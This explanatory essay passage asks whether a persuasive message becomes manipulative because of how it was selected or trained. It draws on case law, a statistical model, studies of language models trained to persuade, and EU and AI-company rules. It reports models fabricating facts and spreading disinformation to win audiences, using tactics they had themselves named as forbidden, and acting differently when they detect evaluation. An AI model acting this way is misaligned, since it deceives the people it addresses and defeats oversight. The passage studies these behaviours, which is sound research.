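The question will rarely have a yes-or-no answer, because a model writes by sampling, and either reward might have led to this leaflet with different probabilities. If the reward for moving readers made the leaflet 10 times as likely as the other reward would have, it explains a good deal about why voters are reading these words. If it made the leaflet only slightly more likely, the developer may have trained the model badly without much affecting what the campaign sent.

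## How much selection for effect is too much?

Selection for effect is probably too much when nothing in the process would have kept a misleading message from being chosen. A much stricter limit is hard to defend, because nearly everyone chooses some words for their effect. Suppose the engineer in history A notices that her first sentence is dull and rewrites it so that her neighbors will keep reading. She has chosen the new wording partly for its effect, but few people would say she has manipulated anybody.

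A process-based account therefore needs a threshold. Here are four candidates and their verdicts on three versions of the pipe leaflet:

| The leaflet is tainted if... | Engineer rewrites her opening | History B | History D |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect contributed to the wording at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the wording would have been different without attention to effect | Yes, strictly speaking | Almost certainly | Very probably |
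| effect mattered more than everything else | No | Yes | Unclear |
| effect decided among drafts that hadn't passed a test of accuracy | No, if she checks her facts | Yes | No |

Lawyers call the kind of cause in the second row a "but-for" cause, because the result would not have happened but for it. If the campaign in history B had picked a draft at random instead of using test readers, it would have had only a one-in-16 chance of sending the same leaflet. In history D, if ten drafts pass the accuracy check, the chance is still only one in ten.

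The published accounts are hard to place on this scale. Pepp and her co-authors set a causal condition, worded as "partly explained" in Cardiff University's summary, that is close to the any-contribution rule. They can use such a weak condition because they also require the influence to bypass people's reasoning, which the engineer's livelier opening doesn't do.

Klenk requires that revealing reasons play a "decisive role", which sets a minimum for concern with reasons rather than a limit on selection for effect. But he also describes manipulators as "completely indifferent" to how they achieve their goals. A campaign that cares a little about showing voters the reasons isn't completely indifferent, though its concern may never decide which draft it sends. "Decisive" could also mean either that the campaign would have rejected the draft if it hadn't revealed reasons, or that revealing reasons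 must matter more than winning votes.

### Mixed motives at work

American courts have faced a similar problem in employment disputes. A Justice Department brief describes "mixed-motive" cases as those in which an employer made a decision for both lawful and unlawful reasons.

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board declined to renew the contract of Doyle, a teacher. He had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and the Court accepted that this call was constitutionally protected speech. He had also argued with cafeteria workers and made an obscene gesture at two students. When he asked for reasons, the superintendent cited both the call and the gesture. A lower court ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision.

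The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. It reasoned that Doyle could end up better off than if he had never made the call, since the board would have to keep him even if it had enough other reasons to let him go. Under the Court's test, the employee must show that the protected conduct was a "motivating factor". The employer can still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision anyway.

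In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Court considered a similar dispute about sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. She had played a key role in winning a $25 million government contract, but even some of her supporters said she was harsh with staff. One partner suggested "a course at charm school", and another told her to wear makeup and jewelry. The firm put her candidacy on hold.

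The firm argued that it had broken the law only if Hopkins's sex had been decisive. Four justices thought instead that once Hopkins proved that her sex had played a motivating part, the firm had to prove that it would have made the same decision without considering her sex. Justice O'Connor agreed that the firm should have to prove this, but only because the partners had relied substantially on Hopkins's sex. She objected to treating a decision as "tainted" merely because an employer was aware of someone's sex.

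Congress later moved closer to the any-contribution rule. According to an ACLU brief, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires an employee to show only that bias was "a motivating factor". An employer who would have made the same decision anyway can still avoid paying damages.

A made-up version of Doyle's case shows how the tests can disagree. Suppose a board drops any teacher whose conduct earns at least ten points of disapproval:

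| Points for the gesture | Points for the call | Did the call contribute? | Was it a but-for cause? | Was it the dominant cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, the board cares mostly about the call but would have dropped the teacher for the gesture alone. So some decisions pass the dominant-cause rule but fail the but-for rule, and others do the reverse, which means the dominant-cause rule isn't just a more lenient version of the but-for rule.

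The but-for rule is harder to apply to a leaflet than to a decision about a job, because a school board either renews a contract or doesn't, while a leaflet can differ in thousands of ways. If the engineer adds a comma because the sentence reads better with it, effect is a but-for cause of her exact wording. So the but-for rule, taken literally, is almost as strict as the any-contribution rule. It is more useful if a critic asks whether the campaign, without selecting for effect, would still have sent a leaflet that gave voters much the same facts with much the same emphasis.

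Employers should give a candidate's sex no weight at all, whereas a writer should give some weight to whether people will read and understand her leaflet. This difference is a strong argument against applying the any-contribution rule to messages.

One idea from *Mt. Healthy* does carry over well. The Court compared Doyle's case with older ones about confessions. In 1944, it had allowed prosecutors to use a second confession, made 12 hours after an involuntary one, if the effect of the earlier coercion had worn off enough. A leaflet could lose its taint in a similar way. If the engineer compares the campaign's winning draft with the survey and rewrites it until it matches what she would have said, the test readers' votes explain much less of the result.

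### Accuracy and effect in 16 drafts

A simple model shows how each method of choosing affects accuracy. Suppose each of the campaign's 16 drafts has an accuracy score and an effect score, both following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the campaign sends the draft with the highest effect score, that score will average 1.77.

The accuracy of the winning draft depends on the correlation between the two scores, ρ. A draft that is *x* standard deviations above average in effect will, on average, be ρ*x* above average in accuracy. Choosing on effect alone therefore gives an expected accuracy of

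1.77 × ρ.

If the campaign adds the two scores together and sends the draft with the highest total, the expected accuracy is

1.77 × √((1 + ρ)/2),

because the square root is the correlation between accuracy and the total. The campaign could also do what it does in history D and throw out inaccurate drafts first. Suppose its checker passes only drafts with above-average accuracy. This table gives the expected scores under each method:

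| How the campaign chooses | Accuracy if ρ = 0 | Effect if ρ = 0 | Accuracy if ρ = −0.3 | Effect if ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 0 | 1.77 | −0.53 | 1.77 |
| Equal weight to accuracy and effect | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Above-average accuracy first, then effect | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 1.12 |

If the scores for effect and accuracy are uncorrelated, a draft chosen for effect alone is, on average, as accurate as one picked at random, though the campaign misses the chance to send a better one. If the correlation is −0.3, the winner's expected accuracy falls as the campaign tests more drafts, reaching −0.97 with 1,000 drafts.

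The accuracy check prevents this. If the scores are uncorrelated, the surviving drafts average 0.80 for accuracy, and so does the winner, however many drafts the campaign tries. If the correlation is negative, the winner's accuracy falls as the number of drafts grows, but never below the checker's cutoff.

More surprisingly, giving the two scores equal weight produces a more accurate leaflet than the check does. When the scores are uncorrelated, even a campaign that gives effect twice as much weight as accuracy gets an average accuracy of 0.79 and a higher average effect than with the check (1.58). That campaign's leaflet is tainted under both the dominant-cause rule and the accuracy-first rule, although voters receive leaflets that are, on average, about as accurate as with the check.

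The check guarantees voters a draft of above-average accuracy, which the weighted score does not. About a fifth of the time, the campaign that counts effect double would send a draft that the checker would have rejected. A voter who gets only one leaflet may reasonably prefer the guarantee to a good average. The checker's strictness also matters, since passing only the top quarter of drafts would raise the average accuracy of those that pass from 0.80 to 1.27. But "above average" means above the average of this campaign's own drafts, which may all be poor. History D avoids that problem if its checker uses a fixed standard.

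The example also shows that a verdict on history D shouldn't depend on the order of the steps. The campaign checked the drafts for accuracy first and then selected for effect. If it had instead ranked all 16 drafts by effect and gone down the list until one passed the check, it would have sent the same leaflet.

It is less clear whether accuracy plays a decisive role in history D. If half the drafts pass and the scores are uncorrelated, the most effective of all 16 drafts passes half the time, and in those cases the check doesn't change which draft is chosen. Even then, the checker would have rejected that draft if it had been inaccurate, which seems enough to show that the campaign isn't completely indifferent to accuracy.

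### Do accuracy and effect pull apart?

The answer seems to depend on who is arguing, what they are arguing for and how researchers measure accuracy. Several of the following studies show what happens to accuracy when someone selects for effect, though none directly measures the correlation in the 16-draft example.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the simpler of their two training methods, a model wrote competing messages, an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winner. The other method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

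In their summary, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. However, the gains are in how often the trained model beat the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie. The sales and vote figures also combine results from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

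The next table keeps each gain with the misleading content from the same run. It shows the largest gain in each setting, plus a run in which disinformation fell:

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Share of messages flagged before training | Share flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama (misrepresentation) | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Llama (disinformation) | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
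| Social media, Qwen (disinformation) | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama (disinformation) | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Disinformation nearly tripled in the third row, but the researchers' automated check still found none in more than 95% of posts. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and other demographics instead of short biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, and so did populism, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Real people chose one trained model's sales pitches over the original model's 56.2% of the time. So training did make messages more effective, at least for sales, but it reduced accuracy less consistently than the headline figures suggest.

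Wei and colleagues found greater harm in their experiment with model prosecutors, where training for effect alone led to several times as many fabrications. Misrepresentation, pressure to believe and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but appeals to logic helped too. A reward for effect doesn't distinguish between these tactics, so the model learns whichever effective ones are easiest to find.

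Other studies found less conflict between persuasion and truth. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), debate strategies selected for persuasion often matched or beat strategies selected for truth when models answered new questions. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the AI present facts, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the original instructions. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Selecting facts may therefore be the most effective way to argue against a false theory.

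### Training for both aims

Wei and colleagues define "aligned persuasion" as changing beliefs as much as possible while keeping the model's conduct above a set standard. This matches the accuracy-first rule, except that their standard covers threats and pressure as well as falsehoods. Their most successful training method, however, works more like a weighted score. The model earned a reward for changing the juror's belief and lost 0.3 points for each of 11 types of misconduct it used. Since belief ran from 0 to 1, using one type of misconduct still increased the model's total reward if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points.

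With this penalty, misconduct fell by about 55% in both models, while the effect on the juror rose by 26% to 27%. Both results improved when the researchers first showed the models examples of honest persuasion written by a stronger model. Misconduct then fell by 72% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one, and the effect on the juror rose by 31% and 49%. So the models could improve on both aims at once, but they gained much less persuasive power than when they were trained for effect alone, which increased the effect on the juror by about 76% and 132%.

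The penalty reduced pressure and threats more than it reduced distortion. This may be because the penalty counted types of misconduct, so a prosecutor who invented six facts lost no more than one who invented a single fact.

Two other approaches show the risk of relying on a model to restrain itself. Telling the models which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the benefit faded as they trained for effect. Their written reasoning sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden just before they used it. Models trained to recognize fabrications became almost perfect at it but kept fabricating. The checker in history D is useful because it throws drafts out, and a campaign that spots inaccurate drafts but sends them anyway is no better than the one in history B.

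### What can an accuracy check miss?

A check that looks at one sentence at a time can miss a misleading message made entirely of true sentences. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. In its experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued that the theory was true with some participants and that it was false with others. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

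Under the experiment's usual instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about equally good at arguing for the theory, which raised belief by 11.9 points, and against it, which lowered belief by 12.9. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model to aim for both accuracy and persuasion, and to use only truthful arguments. It was still about as good at arguing against the theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them.

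So accuracy reduced the model's effect only a little when it was right, but a lot when it was usually wrong. This suggests that the correlation between accuracy and effect varies between campaigns. If the town's pipes really are bad, a strict accuracy check may hardly reduce the campaign's chances.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Even without the instruction to be accurate, the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average.

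Costello and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. The model could present suggestive facts side by side, without their context, so that they seemed to point to a conspiracy. Liang and colleagues found the same paltering in their shopping assistants.

A campaign about lead pipes could mislead people using only true statements. Suppose a survey of 50 kitchen taps finds high lead in five. One draft of a leaflet reports this result. Another lists the five addresses and their readings, and leaves out the other 45 taps. Every line of the second draft is true, so a checker who compares each line with the survey will pass it. If it also frightens more people than the first, the campaign will send it. The accuracy-first rule allows this leaflet, even though it misleads people because it was selected for effect.

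The obvious repair is to check what readers come away believing. The campaign could ask its test readers how many of the town's taps they think have high lead, and reject any draft that leads most of them to guess far above or below one in ten. Under this version of the rule, the campaign could still choose the most persuasive of the remaining drafts, but not one that persuaded people by misleading them about the survey.

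The checker will make mistakes, and these matter more if faults are harder to detect in persuasive drafts. In the 16-draft example, suppose random error accounts for half the variation in the checker's accuracy scores. The true accuracy of the surviving drafts then averages 0.56, not 0.80. The average stays at 0.56 if the errors are unrelated to effect. But if the checker tends to miss the same misleading touches that persuade test readers, the campaign will keep picking drafts that contain them.

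Some impressions also can't be checked against a survey. A leaflet can make two years of roadworks seem trivial without containing any false statements about them, and the town has no agreed standard for how much voters should mind the disruption.

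## Can a message's history be checked and regulated?

An investigator with the right records can often check a message's history, but regulators have rarely decided a case on history alone. The EU's ban on manipulative AI mentions the objective behind a system but also requires likely harm, so it probably wouldn't apply to any of the four pipe leaflets.

### Who has the records?

For a message from a language model, several organizations may each hold part of the evidence:

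| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objectives | What the developer rewarded | The developer |
| Instructions for the reward model or human raters | What a high score meant | The developer, or a contractor that collected the ratings |
| Discarded drafts and their scores | What the winning draft beat, and on what measure | The campaign or its testing firm |
| Generation logs, including prompts | What the campaign asked for and how many drafts it got | The company that runs the model, or the campaign if it runs the model itself |

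In history B, the drafts and scores are nearly enough for the investigator, because they show that the campaign asked test readers how they would vote rather than what they had understood. History C has no rejected drafts, so she needs the training records, which can be misleading. For example, a developer might describe a reward as "user satisfaction", and she would have to read the high-scoring answers to find out that the reward favored flattery.

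Sometimes even the sender doesn't know a message's history. Klenk describes website tools that test several designs on visitors and automatically adopt the winner. The site's owner may only want more sales and never notice that the winning design relies on a trick. If asked why the page looks the way it does, she would answer honestly but couldn't explain it, so the tool's log would be much better evidence.

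### What can an outsider infer?

The four pipe leaflets are identical, so an investigator can't tell from the text which history produced one. She could learn more by comparing two copies of the same model, trained identically except that only one received the persuasion reward. Suppose she asks each copy for thousands of leaflets, and warnings that time is running out appear in 30% of the rewarded copy's leaflets and 5% of the other's. The reward then made such warnings six times as likely, and about five in six of the rewarded copy's warnings are extra, but she can't tell which ones.

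Two training runs can also differ by chance, so she would need several pairs. Usually only the developer can make them, so outsiders have to compare released versions, which differ in many ways at once. That is why Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell what had made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so the model may also behave differently during the comparison.

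An investigator can sometimes detect that a campaign selected a leaflet from several drafts, even if the campaign deleted the others. With the model, the prompt and the scoring method, she can generate many new drafts, score them and see where the leaflet ranks. Best-of-16 sampling makes a text at most 16 times as likely, so one leaflet can multiply her odds that selection took place by at most 16. The KL divergence of about 1.84 nats gives a typical factor of e^1.84, or about 6.3. If she initially thought selection was 50% likely, that factor would raise her estimate to 86%.

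Ten leaflets from separate requests would typically multiply her odds by more than 90 million, so a sender who always selects is much easier to catch than one who selected once. But this test only distinguishes selected drafts from unselected drafts by the same model. A talented human could also write a leaflet that scores near the top.

### What does the EU AI Act prohibit?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system that relies on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause someone significant harm,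 or be reasonably likely to.

The ban in the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behavior. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers later added the word "effect" so that it would also cover unintended distortion.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, apply the ban on manipulation even to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly during training. It might also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. The Commission adds that the objective can belong to the system itself, and that companies often don't mention a manipulative objective in their documents.

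One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. If the company should have expected some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the company wanted to make people healthier.

The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate measures against any serious harm that is reasonably likely. It gives no general test for telling incidental behavior from a learned technique. On an etiological account of function, the test would be whether training favored the behavior because of its effect on people. The comparison between two copies of a model would be good evidence of whether it did.

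The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Suppose the town is in the EU. The AI Act doesn't cover history A, or history B if humans wrote and tested the drafts. In history C, the developer's reward is some evidence of an objective. But an accurate leaflet about lead doesn't impair voters' ability to make an informed decision, and replacing the pipes is unlikely to do them significant harm. The leaflet that listed only the five bad taps out of 50 would come closer to a violation, because the Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead. A regulator would still have to show likely harm.

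The harm requirement also excludes some manipulation from the ban. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. On Klenk's indifference view, the chatbot is probably manipulative, since subliminal techniques don't show smokers their reasons for quitting.

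Training a model to persuade doesn't by itself violate the Act either. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and the Commission says this leaves developers free to experiment with techniques that might be illegal in a consumer product. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

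The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a). It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). How a company made its system matters more under the new bans. A company can break the law without intending its system to produce such material if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make that outcome foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate. A manipulation ban could use the same approach, with the training reward as evidence of what the company should have expected.

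The Act's record-keeping duties may help more in checking a message's history than its ban on manipulation does. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained a model and what they optimized it for, and show regulators the records on request, though many open-source models are exempt. The rules on models are enforceable from August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

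The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter duties to keep documents and logs. But the July amendment delayed most of the high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems, they now start on December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Even then, voters won't receive the technical documents, which will go to regulators.

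### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. It covers referendums and local votes as well as elections for office. Political ads must carry a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor and gives details such as the amount spent.

The strictest rules cover the use of personal data to target online political ads. Advertisers must collect the data from the people they target, who must explicitly and separately consent to its use for political advertising. Advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions. Organizations that target ads must keep records of their methods, assess the risks every year, and tell recipients the main targeting criteria and whether AI was used.

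These process rules cover how a campaign chooses who receives a message, but not how it chooses the message itself. The pipe campaign sends the same leaflet to every voter, so it isn't targeting anyone. It could test 16 drafts or 1,000 without having to mention them in the notice. If it used personal data to send different drafts to different people online, it would need their consent, even if every draft was accurate.

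### What do Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit?

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave and separate rules for customers.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also considers it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. This is closer to a process rule, because a voter might well be upset to learn about the 16 drafts. But these rules cover Claude's own attempts to influence people, and don't prevent it from writing a persuasive essay for someone who asks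 for one.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says its models must not pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. It allows general political persuasion, but not messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

The companies' rules for customers differ more. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning, so the pipe campaign wouldn't have been allowed to use its models even for a leaflet like the engineer's. Anthropic relaxed its policy in 2025 to allow campaign material unless it was deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters.

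The table shows what the main clauses turn on:

| Rule | Clause | Process, mechanism or outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Mechanism |
| AI Act | Objective of distorting behavior | Process |
| AI Act | Effect of distorting behavior by impairing decisions | Mechanism and outcome |
| AI Act | Significant harm, actual or likely | Outcome |
| Political advertising regulation | Consent, data limits and records for targeting | Process, but only the choice of readers |
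| Anthropic's constitution | No exploiting weaknesses or biases | Mechanism |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence that Claude wouldn't want to disclose | Process, as a warning sign |
| Anthropic's usage policy | No targeting voters | Process |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No steering users toward the model's own agenda | Process and mechanism |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No exploiting a person's or group's characteristics for political ends | Process and mechanism |
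| OpenAI's usage policies | No political campaigning | The customer's purpose, whatever the message |

The company rules govern what models and customers may do, but a reader can't learn from them what the developer rewarded in training. The constitution and the Model Spec describe how a model should behave, which may differ from how it does behave.

### Should the law regulate history?

The best reason to regulate a message's history is that regulators can act before anyone proves damage. In the pipe vote, damage might never be proved, because every voter gets the same leaflet, leaving no comparison group, and the vote is over before a study could start. A regulator could inspect the training reward before the campaign prints anything. That inspection would also be relevant to every other message the model writes, on any topic.

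Regulating how messages are made would also take some of the burden off readers. Klenk criticizes definitions of manipulation as hidden influence partly because they encourage telling potential victims to be more alert, when it would make more sense to regulate the manipulator. Being more alert wouldn't help a voter discover 15 drafts she never saw.

One objection is that people can hide records or avoid making them. A campaign can run an openly available model on its own computers and delete the losing drafts. It can also train a model on past winning drafts, so that there are no losing drafts to find. A strict rule might then mostly catch organizations that keep good records.

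A campaign could put its drafts and scores in a file and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The campaign could keep its drafts private during the vote, and an auditor could later confirm that the file was the original. But the auditor couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether the campaign had left some drafts out of the file.

A rule about a message's history would also cover harmless messages. A water company might test several versions of a "boil your water" notice to see which works best. The engineer might ask three neighbors which opening they prefer. If either had to file a report, some useful messages would be late or never go out. Process rules can make lawful speech harder to publish. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in 2025, and both blamed the practical demands and legal uncertainty of the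 EU's advertising regulation. Campaigns would also have reason to worry about handing over their drafts, since the government that receives them may be their opponent in the vote.

A narrower rule could require only large campaigns and AI developers to keep records, and let an independent auditor see them after a specific complaint. If the records were missing, the auditor could assume they would have counted against the sender, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. This would make deleting them riskier, though it wouldn't help if nobody was suspicious enough to complain.
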